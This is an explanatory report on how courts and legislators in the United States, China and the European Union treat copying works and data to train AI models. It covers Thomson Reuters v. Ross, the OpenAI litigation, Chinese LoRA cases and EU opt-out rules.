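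Ross Intelligence, a startup, wanted to build a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions in plain language. The ABA Journal reports that Westlaw refused to license its headnotes to Ross because Ross was a competitor. According to the opinion by Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Ross then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the passages they graded "great" were most often the ones that Westlaw had linked to those headnotes. Ross's system learned from these examples which passages answered which questions.

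The system was not generative. It could not write a sentence of its own, and its users saw only passages from public court opinions.

Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute for a jury in 2023. He revisited that decision in February 2025 and rejected Ross's fair-use defence, as Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains. Thomson Reuters had claimed that Ross infringed 21,787 headnotes. Bibas compared 2,830 of them with the memos and the underlying opinions, and found that Ross had plainly copied 2,243. He left the rest for trial.

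On appeal, three judges of the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, first held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright. Westlaw's editors had chosen which legal issue to cover, which facts to include and how to put the point briefly, and these choices showed a "creative spark", according to the opinion as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). An alphabetical telephone directory had failed to meet this same low standard in *Feist*. The judges left open whether a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word would meet it, because none of the 2,243 headnotes was a word-for-word copy.

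The judges then turned to fair use, and Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, sets out their reasoning on each factor. Ross stressed that it had used the headnotes only inside its training process. The judges accepted that this was arguably a slight difference but looked at what the training was for. They called the use "minimally transformative, at best" because Westlaw uses headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same.

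Ross compared itself to Google and to software firms that courts had allowed to copy code. The judges replied that Google's search tool could lead readers to buy the books, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. The software firms had needed to copy code to make their programs work with other people's. Ross could have written its questions from about ten million free court opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the court held that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

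The second factor slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and mostly factual. On the third, Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That is the share for the 21,787 headnotes in dispute; the 2,243 are only about 0.008%.) The appeals court answered that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had needed none of them. Bibas had decided this factor in Ross's favour.

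The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters because Ross meant its product to substitute for Westlaw. Ross advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. The judges also found that a market for licensing headnotes as training data was developing quickly, and noted that Thomson Reuters already trained its own AI products on them. Mills concludes that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That conclusion overstates the ruling, which also relied on direct competition and a nearly identical purpose.

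The table shows how the three courts applied the factors. "For" means that a factor favoured fair use.

| Copying | Purpose | Nature of the work | Amount | Market | Fair use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training copies | For | Against | For | For | Yes |
| Anthropic's scans of purchased books | For | Slightly against | For | Neutral | Yes |
| Anthropic's downloaded library | Against | Against | Against | Against | No |
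| Meta's training on downloaded books | For | Against | For | For, on this evidence | Yes |
| Ross's training on headnotes | Against | Slightly for | Against | Against | No |

Supporters of broad fair use were unhappy with the result. Authors Alliance, a group for writers who want their work to circulate widely, complains in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misapplied the merger doctrine. Under that doctrine, copyright does not protect wording if there are only a few ways to express the idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule may well be such a case, although the 2,243 headnotes did differ from the wording of the judicial opinions. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the law professor Matthew Sag had criticized Bibas's ruling for treating market harm as the most important factor, although the Supreme Court no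 longer ranks the factors. Chhabria also treats market harm as the most important factor, so the objection applies to *Kadrey* too.

Ross relied on an April 2026 ruling in which the same appeals court considered UpCodes, a company that publishes technical standards after legislators have made them part of the law. Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UPCODES Inc* reports that the judges thought the company's fair-use defence would probably succeed, even though it copied whole standards and made money. Ross's lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) at oral argument that this ruling required a decision in Ross's favour. But UpCodes had to copy the standards to tell people what the law was, whereas Ross could have used the opinions themselves. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that by early November Ross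 had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question".

Copyright owners welcomed the decision in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, although it is narrow. The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's system was not generative, and its decisions do not bind judges in California or New York. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the decision to reach further. The court's approach could affect chatbots. If judges focus on the product rather than the training, a model that helps people write software has little in common with the novels it learned from, while a model trained on one novelist's books to imitate her is much closer to the Ross case.

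### Two government positions

The US Copyright Office published an advance version of its report on AI training in May 2025, before any of these decisions except Bibas's. The Office concluded that some training is fair use and some is not. It found the strongest case for fair use in non-commercial research whose results do not reproduce parts of the works, and the weakest where companies copy huge numbers of works to produce competing material, especially if they obtained the works illegally.

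The Office rejected the comparison between AI training and human reading, partly because people remember what they read imperfectly, while a computer makes exact copies. It accepted market dilution as a type of harm but admitted that this was "uncharted territory". It thought lost licensing fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. Knowingly using unauthorised copies should, in its view, weigh against a developer without deciding the case. The Office wanted to give the licensing market time to grow, so it did not recommend a new law.

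Judges do not have to follow the Copyright Office's report. The day after it appeared, the White House dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, who then challenged her dismissal in court. President Trump said that July that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book used to train their models.

In September 2026 the Justice Department supported OpenAI and Microsoft in the New York litigation against them. It told the judge that training generative tools on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Ross quickly pointed the Third Circuit to the filing. Thomson Reuters replied that the filing did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*, and the judges ruled against Ross later that month.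 The filing represents the administration's position but, like the Copyright Office's report, does not bind the New York court.

### Ten million works in New York

*In re OpenAI*, the case in which the Justice Department intervened, could produce the most important ruling so far on chatbots. It combines lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors and by news publishers, including *The New York Times*. The publishers' infringement claims alone cover 10.8 million works.

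In early September 2026, Microsoft asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, that training the model behind its Copilot assistant was fair use. The news organisations opposed such a ruling in October. According to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*, they warned that the companies imagine a world where they can freely copy entire articles.

On 30 October OpenAI published extracts from 20 filings that supported fair use. The filers included library associations, the American Council of the Blind, law professors, an investment firm and the US government. OpenAI accused the *Times* of seeking "an undeserved payday". Rijo points out that OpenAI's selection contained no filings supporting the publishers, so it does not show how opinion is divided.

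It also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither side. The foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT probably exceeds fair use when it fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers. This distinction is sensible because a model that has learned grammar and general knowledge from old articles does not replace any of them. A reader who gets a close copy of this morning's article from a chatbot, however, has little reason to visit the newspaper's site.

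The *Times* complaint also included evidence that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked, namely examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of the newspaper's articles nearly word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had used manipulative prompts to get them. Even if ordinary users rarely see such passages, the court cannot assume, as Alsup did, that the models' answers contain no protected text.

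The New York court must follow the appeals court that decided both the Google and Texaco cases. OpenAI can cite Google for the value of analysing whole texts. The publishers can cite Texaco to argue that lost licence fees count as harm, and can point to news companies that have already sold such licences, some to OpenAI.

The parties were still waiting for a ruling on 2 November 2026. If the publishers won on all 10.8 million works and qualified for statutory damages on each, even the minimum award would be $8.1 billion. The total could be much smaller, because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. OpenAI could therefore argue that a day's newspaper counts as one work, no matter how many of its articles the company copied.

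## How does Chinese law treat copied works and data?

American officials and companies have complained about copying in China for decades, and people often explain the copying by saying that China has no tradition of intellectual property. William Alford, an American scholar of Chinese law, made the best-known version of this argument in *To Steal a Book Is an Elegant Offense* (1995). He argued that imperial governments regulated printing mainly to suppress dangerous books and keep official texts accurate, not to reward authors. Educated people learned by memorising and quoting the classics, and Confucius said that he transmitted and did not create, so neither rulers nor readers had much reason to treat a text as its writer's property. The title recalls an excuse from Lu Xun's story "Kong Yiji" (1919), in which a failed scholar insists that taking a book doesn't count as stealing.

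### From printers' notices to the WTO

Some early Chinese printers objected to copying. In the 1190s a Sichuan publisher printed a notice in a work of history saying that he had applied to the authorities and that nobody was allowed to reprint it. Zheng Chengsi, a leading Chinese copyright scholar, treated such notices as an early form of copyright. Alford saw them as by-products of official control over printing rather than signs of a general right for authors.

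*Pirates and Publishers* (2019), by the historian Fei-Hsien Wang, describes a copyright system that Shanghai's booksellers ran themselves in the early twentieth century. Their guild registered titles, heard complaints and punished members who reprinted one another's books, often when the state could not enforce its own law. Chinese publishers already knew about foreign copyright by then, so Wang's evidence does little to challenge Alford's account of earlier centuries. But it does undermine the idea that Chinese culture makes copyright unworkable. Trade may also explain weak copyright protection better than culture does. The United States gave most foreign authors no copyright until 1891, and American publishers freely reprinted British novels, because a country that imports more books than it exports gains from copying them.

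China's first copyright statute dates from 1910. The Communist government abolished the previous regime's laws in 1949. It passed its first copyright statute in 1990, partly because of American trade pressure. China joined the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, in 1992 and the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. WTO members must treat wilful "copyright piracy on a commercial scale" as a crime.

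In 2007 the United States complained to the WTO that China did not treat all commercial-scale copyright piracy as a crime, as WTO rules require. Chinese prosecutors could charge a copier only if the copying met at least one fixed threshold, such as 500 copies or 50,000 yuan in sales. The WTO panel ruled in 2009 that "commercial scale" means the scale of ordinary commercial activity for a given product in a given market. By that standard, 499 copies might be a commercial quantity of one product but not of another. The United States had not produced enough evidence about Chinese markets to prove its case, so the panel left the thresholds in place without endorsing them. It did rule against a Chinese provision that denied copyright to works the censors had banned, and China removed the provision in 2010.

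Chinese courts received more than half a million new intellectual property cases in 2024. Rouse's *News cases from China April 2026* (2026) reports that 589 local courts can hear such cases, and that the Supreme People's Court's own intellectual property division accepted 24,600 in its first seven years. That division mostly hears technical disputes such as patent appeals, so the figure is a poor guide to how many disputes involve books or pictures. Copyright officials can also fine infringers without going to court.

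China has criminally prosecuted people for using AI to infringe copyright. According to China Daily's *Beijing court hands AI copyright violators up to 18 months in prison* (2025), four people used AI software to alter illustrations they had found online and sold more than 3,000 jigsaw puzzles made from the results. They earned over 270,000 yuan (about $37,500) before one of the illustrators saw her work on sale and told the police. The case concerned the pictures on the puzzles, not how the software was trained.

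### A closed list of exceptions

Whether a developer may copy works to train a model depends first on Article 24 of the Copyright Law. The article lists twelve uses that require neither permission nor payment, such as private study, quotation in a review, and copying small amounts for teaching or research. A thirteenth item covers other uses that a law or administrative regulation allows. Even a listed use must not interfere with the normal use of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Lawyers call this a three-step test because a use must be on the list and meet both conditions.

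In *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, a law firm's checklist for AI developers, 蔡 and 邱 (2026) conclude that unlicensed training fails at the first step because none of the listed uses covers it and no other law or regulation has added it. They regard training on works from unlawful sources as infringement in any case. On this reading, a Chinese judge lacks an American judge's power to excuse uses that the legislature did not foresee.

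Some lawyers think Chinese judges have more freedom than this. In 2011 the Supreme People's Court told judges that in special cases, where innovation or commercial development truly required it, they could weigh nearly the same four factors as American judges. Lou (2025), in *Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that the last two steps of the Chinese test allow judges to consider the American factors. 蔡 and 邱 report the opposing view, that the factors can at most help a judge decide whether a use is on the list.

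The guidance came up when the novelist Mian Mian sued Google in Beijing for scanning one of her books. The trial court held that showing readers short snippets was lawful but scanning the whole book was not, and it ordered Google to pay her a few thousand yuan. The appeal judges upheld this in 2013. They accepted that copying a complete work might sometimes be fair use but found that Google had not shown that its scanning qualified. Two years later an American appeals court ruled that the same scanning programme was lawful, so the two countries' courts reached different results despite China's more flexible approach.

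China's AI regulations have not settled whether training on copyrighted works is lawful. The Interim Measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and Article 7 forbids providers to infringe other people's intellectual property, as Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh note in *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2026). But the Measures do not define infringement, so a developer who thinks training is lawful can comply with Article 7 and train as before. Draft rules from the National Data Administration would also forbid AI companies to infringe copyright, according to 财闻's news report *国家数据局：人工智能企业不得侵害他人隐私、商业秘密、著作权等合法权益* (26 November 2026).

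### Ultraman in two courts

China's first ruling on copyright infringement by a generative AI service concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In Guangzhou, the owner of the Chinese rights sued a company whose website generated pictures on request. A user who asked for an Ultraman received one that closely resembled the original. The company only passed requests to another firm's system and had not trained the model.

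The Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on 8 February 2024 that the company had copied and adapted Ultraman without permission. Many of the pictures added new features but kept the character's original ones. The court also found that the company had not taken reasonable care, because it offered no way to complain, did not warn users against infringement and did not label its pictures as AI-generated. It ordered the company to block such pictures, for example by filtering keywords, and to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. The owner had asked for Ultraman to be removed from the training data, but the court refused because the company had not done any training itself.

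The Hangzhou case was more closely related to model training. According to Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI generated content and copyright infringement in China*, the defendant ran Tentacle AI, a platform for generating images and training models. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and trained LoRA models, small add-ons that other users could then apply to generate images of him.

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the large model's weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. If one layer of the model is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, retraining it means adjusting a million numbers. Training a LoRA can instead mean adjusting only the 16,000 numbers in two narrow grids, of 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, whose product is a correction for the whole layer. A user can therefore teach a model one character from a few dozen pictures.

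In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the platform had helped its users infringe, because it took too little care over what they published. The court ordered it to delete the infringing pictures and LoRA models and pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,200. The rights holder also wanted the platform to delete all its Ultraman material and data. The court refused, and its explanation includes the best-known Chinese passage on AI training.

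The court reasoned that generative AI generally uses earlier works to learn their ideas, style and patterns, keeps them only temporarily and does not show them to the public. It said training may be fair use if there is no evidence that it aims to use a work's original expression, affects the work's normal use or unreasonably harms the owner. Lou points out that the court raised Article 24 itself, as the platform had not relied on it.

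The passage doesn't fit the facts of the case well, because people train an Ultraman LoRA to reproduce Ultraman's original features, and such training would probably have failed the court's first condition. The court ordered the platform to delete the LoRA models that embodied those features. The passage would be more useful to a company that trains a general model on millions of pictures, but the case didn't involve such a company. The rights holder appealed only on unfair competition, and in December 2024 the appeal court upheld the judgment without deciding whether training was fair use.

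Lou compares the 30,000 yuan with the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic paid to settle *Bartz*, and suggests that such sums help courts measure the market for training licences. The comparison is doubtful because neither sum is a price for training. The Hangzhou platform paid for its part in spreading infringing pictures and models, and Anthropic paid for books it had downloaded.

### Medusa in Shanghai

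On 29 April 2026, the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld a copyright-infringement ruling against a user surnamed Li and cleared the platform, according to MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026). Li had used more than 20 pictures of Medusa, a character in the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*, to train two LoRA models. He published and sold the models, which let other people generate images of her.

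Without discussing fair use, the court held that copyright's reproduction right covers only acts that create a new copy from which someone can perceive the work, directly or indirectly. Putting Medusa's pictures into the training process did not by itself infringe that right. Infringement occurred only when the model produced a picture substantially similar to the original. The court described a LoRA as a statistical compression rather than an encoding of the pictures, and said a trained model will not necessarily reproduce the works it learned from.

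This would help developers more than fair use does, because they need no exception for an act that copyright does not cover. But the court's reasoning leaves a gap, because someone must collect the pictures before a model can be trained on them, and a stored picture is a copy that people can look at. The ruling therefore offers little help to a company that keeps a library of downloaded novels, as Anthropic did. A week before the ruling, *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (叶, 赵 and 陆, 2026), a guide to AI disputes by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, had warned that loading and storing works on a server for training could well infringe the reproduction right.

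The court held the platform not liable because it had only supplied the technical tools. The platform checked models before publication, let people report them and removed the infringing ones when notified. The court also thought that an ordinary check would not easily have revealed the similarity to Medusa.

None of these cases involved a large-model developer that had chosen the training material itself. A 2023 lawsuit in the Beijing Internet Court addresses that situation more directly. Four illustrators sued the company behind the social media platform Xiaohongshu, alleging that it had used their pictures to train its drawing tool, Trik AI. The court heard the case in June 2024. In their November 2026 review, 蔡 and 邱 still conclude that no Chinese case settles whether a developer may train on works it has gathered itself.

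### What the Supreme People's Court left open

China's highest court left open the question of training AI on works without permission when it issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. The court said in its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (最高人民法院, 2026), that it had left out issues on which it could not reach a consensus. Li Jian, the head of its intellectual property division, told a reporter that training on works without permission was one of them (刘, *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, 2026).

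安 (2026), in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, summarises the arguments about free training from the court's official commentary. Supporters compared it to human learning and said that it does not usually reproduce the works or interfere with their normal use. They added that asking every owner would be extremely expensive because the owners are so numerous and scattered. Opponents answered that models sometimes reproduce works or generate competing ones, and that a single rule would ignore the differences between commercial and non-commercial training. They also said that the fair-use provisions of the Copyright Law cannot be read to cover training.

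The opponents have the better argument about the present law. The cost of asking millions of owners for permission is a good reason to write a new exception, but Article 24 does not contain one now. A legislature could also deal with that cost by making developers pay into a central fund. For now, the court plans to use selected reference cases to guide judges, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court's newspaper, 人民法院报.

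The guidance does address what models produce. A company cannot escape liability just because a machine generated the infringing picture. Judges should consider how much control each party had, what precautions it took, what it earned, and who supplied the training data. The copyright owner must first show that the AI system produced the content and that it is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer that denies infringement must then give evidence about where its training data came from and how it trained the model. This requirement could matter a great deal because Chinese courts lack the broad American procedure that makes each side hand over internal documents before trial. American authors used that procedure to learn how Anthropic had obtained their books.

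*机器学习的版权规则*, by the Chinese legal scholar 李, had already proposed a more detailed rule. Training would fall outside copyright if the model does not use a work's expression, as when a system learns to recognise faces from photographs. An exception would cover models that learn from many authors' expression in general, but copyright owners could opt out. A developer imitating one particular author would need permission, while scientific research would not. The advantage of this scheme is that it treats a model that imitates a novelist differently from a translation tool, but it would be harder to apply to a general chatbot, which can do both with the same weights.

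### Steel prices and voice recordings

Much valuable data does not qualify as a work under copyright law. A list of prices, for example, lacks the originality required in both China and the United States, but its collector may still want to stop others from copying it. Article 127 of China's Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, provides only that where other laws protect data or virtual property, those laws apply. The article recognises that data may deserve protection but grants no right itself.

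Chinese courts have mostly filled this gap with unfair competition law. In 2016 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a 2 million yuan award against Maimai, a professional networking app that had taken user data from the social network Weibo. A year later, a Shanghai court upheld a 3 million yuan award against the search company Baidu, which had shown many restaurant reviews from the site Dianping in its own services. Dianping allowed search engines to crawl its pages, but the court did not accept this as permission to republish the reviews so fully that people no longer needed to visit Dianping. 叶 and colleagues describe a similar test for companies that gather training data, under which large-scale scraping may be unfair competition if it substantially replaces the original service or free-rides on another firm's data in bad faith.

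For years judges based such rulings on a general duty of honest dealing. In 2025 the legislature added a specific rule to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, effective that October. Businesses may not use improper means, such as fraud, coercion or bypassing technical protections, to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. A company that scrapes an open website can argue that it bypassed no technical protections, so courts will still have to decide which other methods are improper.

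This protection can extend to data that a company has already released under a licence. *说法”特别策划* (2026), a legal feature from People's Daily Online (人民网), describes a company that spent almost three years collecting speech data, then found part of it on another firm's website, where registered users could download it. The facts match *Datatang v. Yinmu*, which the Beijing Intellectual Property Court decided in 2024. Datatang had released that part of the collection under a licence, so it was not a trade secret, and the selection of recordings was not original enough for copyright. The court still ruled for Datatang, because Datatang had invested in collecting the data and Yinmu had ignored the licence. Yinmu had to pay about 100,000 yuan.

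Courts have protected AI models in a similar way. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) reports that a Beijing court found that a company had competed unfairly by using the structure and parameters of another firm's model for a feature that turns pictures into comics. This was the first such ruling in China, and it concerned copying the model itself rather than training on its answers.

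However, not every collector wins. *明晰数字权益边界 保障创新发展活力* (2026), an article in China's *Legal Daily* (法治日报), describes a steelmaker that regularly posted its factory prices in customer chat groups that anyone could join. A data company gathered these and other firms' prices, processed them with its own algorithm and published the results, some of them under the steelmaker's name. The steelmaker thought those figures were poor and sued.

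In a dispute between a steelmaker and a data company, two Shanghai courts held that openly shared prices were public data, not a trade secret. They accepted that the steelmaker had a right to hold its data, but also that the data company was exercising a right to process and use it. The steelmaker had known for some time that the company was collecting the data and had not objected. *Legal Daily* concludes that publishing data does not give its source exclusive control over it, and that others may continue to process it.

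### Three rights instead of one owner

The courts took these rights from a national policy of December 2022, known in China as the "Twenty Data Measures". Without settling who owns data, the policy divides control of it into three rights: to hold data, to process and use it, and to market products made from it. Different people can have different rights in the same data at the same time, as a landlord and a tenant do in a field. Unlike tenants growing crops, however, many companies can analyse the same steel prices without getting in each other's way. In China, only a statute can create property rights that bind everyone, so the policy could not create them.

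Chinese scholars disagree about whether to pass a law on rights in data. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University has proposed that the people or businesses from whom data originates should own it, while the firms that process it get a separate right to use and profit from it. This would give companies a defined right that they could sell or license. Cui Guobin, also at Tsinghua, prefers a narrower right that would let the collectors of large public datasets stop others from copying a substantial part of them. Zhou Hanhua, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, thinks it is a mistake to look for an owner, because data is valuable when it circulates and exclusive rights would obstruct that.

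The steel case supports Zhou's concern. If the steelmaker had owned its prices, it could have stopped an outside firm from reporting on them and perhaps from publishing unflattering figures. The voice-data case is harder to reconcile with his concern, since Datatang would have less reason to spend three years on recordings if a rival could offer them for free. But existing law protected Datatang without making it an owner, which weakens the argument for a new property right.

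The government has not committed to one approach. In its "AI+" policy of 26 August 2025, it promised data-property and copyright rules "adapted to AI development", in Lou's translation, and said that publicly funded copyright content should become available where the law allows. Lou takes this as support for broad and flexible fair use, but the wording is equally consistent with compulsory payments or an official market for licences.

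The Supreme People's Court's 2026 guidance is clearer about developers' own data. Judges should protect data that an AI developer has lawfully collected, created, bought or licensed, and should apply copyright law to datasets that qualify as works. For a dataset full of copied novels, that protection depends on the unanswered question of whether copying them for training infringes copyright. If it does, a developer can hardly claim to have obtained the dataset lawfully. The guidance is more permissive about personal information. Developers may generally train on a reasonable amount of lawfully public personal data unless the person has expressly refused, but they need consent if the effect on that person would be serious.

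### Stricter and looser than the United States

No Chinese statute or supreme court ruling says that AI companies may train on copyrighted works without a license, and China's written copyright exceptions are stricter than the American fair-use test. In July 2025, President Trump said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for everything their models learn from, and added that "China is not doing it". That may be true of Chinese companies in practice, but Chinese law has not excused them.

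China also gives more protection than the United States to data that is not original. In *Feist*, a telephone company could not use copyright to stop a rival from copying its listings. A Chinese court would probably agree about copyright, but it might still rule against the rival for unfair competition if the copied directory replaced the original. An American company in the same position usually has to rely on a contract, which does not bind anyone who has not agreed to it.

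Copyright infringement is a crime in China only if the copier aims to make a profit. The United States dropped that requirement in 1997, after the LaMacchia case, so Chinese criminal law is looser than American law in this respect.

The largest difference is how much a developer might have to pay. Chinese courts can multiply provable damages by up to five for serious and deliberate infringement. When a loss is hard to prove, they can award between 500 yuan and 5 million yuan, and awards in the AI cases have been near the bottom of that range. If a Chinese court applied the 500-yuan minimum to each of the 482,460 works in the *Bartz* settlement, the total would be about 241 million yuan, or $34 million, compared with $362 million at the American minimum. Chinese copyright owners would find it harder to reach that total, because they generally have to join a lawsuit themselves, whereas an American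 class action includes everyone who does not opt out.

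## What rules have Europe, Britain and other countries chosen for AI training?

American and Chinese judges have had to apply general copyright rules to AI training, because neither country's legislature has written specific rules for it. Several other countries have text-and-data-mining exceptions, which permit people to copy works to analyse them by computer. Legislators wrote most of these exceptions before ChatGPT, and disagreed about whether copyright owners should be able to object.

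To compare the rules, suppose a company's crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, copies a million news articles from a site that anyone can read for free. The publisher owns the copyright in the articles, and its site carries a machine-readable notice refusing AI training. The company ignores the notice, trains a general chatbot on the articles and sells access to the chatbot. All the copying takes place in the country whose law applies.

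### The European opt-out

The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns and trends. The directive contains two copyright exceptions for such mining. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and owners cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the owner has expressly reserved the right to do so.

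The company in the example cannot use Article 3 because it is not a research organisation, and it cannot use Article 4 because of the publisher's notice. It therefore infringes unless it buys a licence. Article 4 also lets people keep copies only as long as the mining requires, so a permanent library like Anthropic's would probably not qualify even if no author had objected.

Some lawyers doubt that Article 4, the EU's 2019 copyright exception for text and data mining, was meant for models that can write news articles themselves. But the definition of mining is broad enough to include training these models, since training extracts patterns from text. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) reports that the Budapest Court of Appeal has already treated large-scale scraping as mining. On that view, Article 4 would govern almost all automated reading of the open web.

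### How a publisher says no

An owner of online content can opt out by "machine-readable means". The usual method is robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages of a website. A publisher can use it to block OpenAI's training crawler by name. A separate Google label, Google-Extended, lets a site refuse Gemini training and still appear in search results. The file won't block a new crawler whose name the publisher doesn't know, unless it blocks every crawler the publisher has not approved. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common signal against training, so publishers would not have to list each crawler.

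The file applies to a website rather than to a work wherever it appears. If another site reprints an article and has no such file, a crawler will find no objection there. Journalists who keep the copyright in their articles usually can't edit their publisher's file.

It is less clear whether an ordinary sentence in a site's terms of use is "machine-readable". This question came up in a German case about LAION, a non-profit association that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The dataset contains links and descriptions rather than pictures, but LAION's software had to download each picture to check that it matched its description. One picture, by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, came from an agency's website whose terms prohibited automated downloading, and Kneschke sued in Hamburg.

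In 2024 the regional court held that LAION had copied the picture but was protected by the German version of Article 3. Building a free dataset counted as research, even though companies could use it too. Article 3 has no opt-out, and the court only suggested in passing that an opt-out written in plain language might be machine-readable. The ruling is therefore weak support for Utsunomiya and colleagues, who cite it to show that developers must strictly obey opt-outs.

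A Hamburg appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. It thought Article 4 protected LAION too, because Kneschke had not shown that software could reliably understand such terms in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. By this reasoning, the same sentence could be a valid opt-out today, since language models can easily read terms of use.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026), and Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the court will rule on 17 December. Even if LAION wins again, companies that train on its dataset will not automatically be safe, because they have to download the pictures themselves. To do that, a commercial company must rely on Article 4, which lets rights holders opt out.

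### Dolphins in Lake Balaton

The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, arose from a news article about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, published the article in July 2023, and a user later asked Google's chatbot to summarise it. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chatbot added details that were not in the article, describing a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, and critics who feared for the animals.

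Like Company sued Google under a right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications. It did not claim copyright in the articles. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who proposes a ruling to the judges, published his opinion on 3 November 2026.

Szpunar advised the court not to answer the training questions. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of them. But he added that Article 4 generally permits training on protected works, according to the press release on his opinion, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

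Under Szpunar's limits, as KIberblick describes them, developers may not take works from plainly illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protections, and they must respect opt-outs. He accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid ways to opt out, and would accept terms of use if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This agrees with the Hamburg appeals court's approach.

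These views on training carry less authority than they may seem to. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), Szpunar warns that on hypothetical matters he sometimes gives "a provisional view only". An exception for training also may not cover everything a model retains. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a Munich court held that the exception did not cover song lyrics a model had memorised.

Most of the case concerns the chatbot's answers. When a user asks a question, Gemini can fetch web pages and base its reply on them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Szpunar thinks this can infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts is allowed, as it was for the telephone listings in Feist. Google would be responsible if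 such copying were part of its business model or if it had not taken credible precautions.

The part of the opinion on training favours Google, although Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presents the opinion as bad news for the company. Rijo reports that even the dolphin answer does not seem to meet Szpunar's test. That answer makes up a swimming pool, so it can hardly replace the article.

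The judges have begun deliberating and have not set a date for judgment. They often follow opinions like Szpunar's but do not have to. If they follow this one, they will leave the training questions unanswered, so developers may learn more about opt-outs from the German ruling.

### What developers must disclose

Opting out of AI training does little for copyright owners if they can't tell whether developers have complied. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act tries to address this. Since August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. For models already on the market when these duties began, providers have until August 2027 to publish the summaries. The Act also covers models trained outside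 the EU.

The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Companies that sign it promise to collect only lawfully accessible works when crawling the web, to follow robots.txt and to reduce the risk of answers that infringe copyright. They also have to tell copyright owners how their crawlers work, as Kyrychenko and colleagues describe. Much of this depends on trust, since officials mostly learn about a developer's filtering from its own documents.

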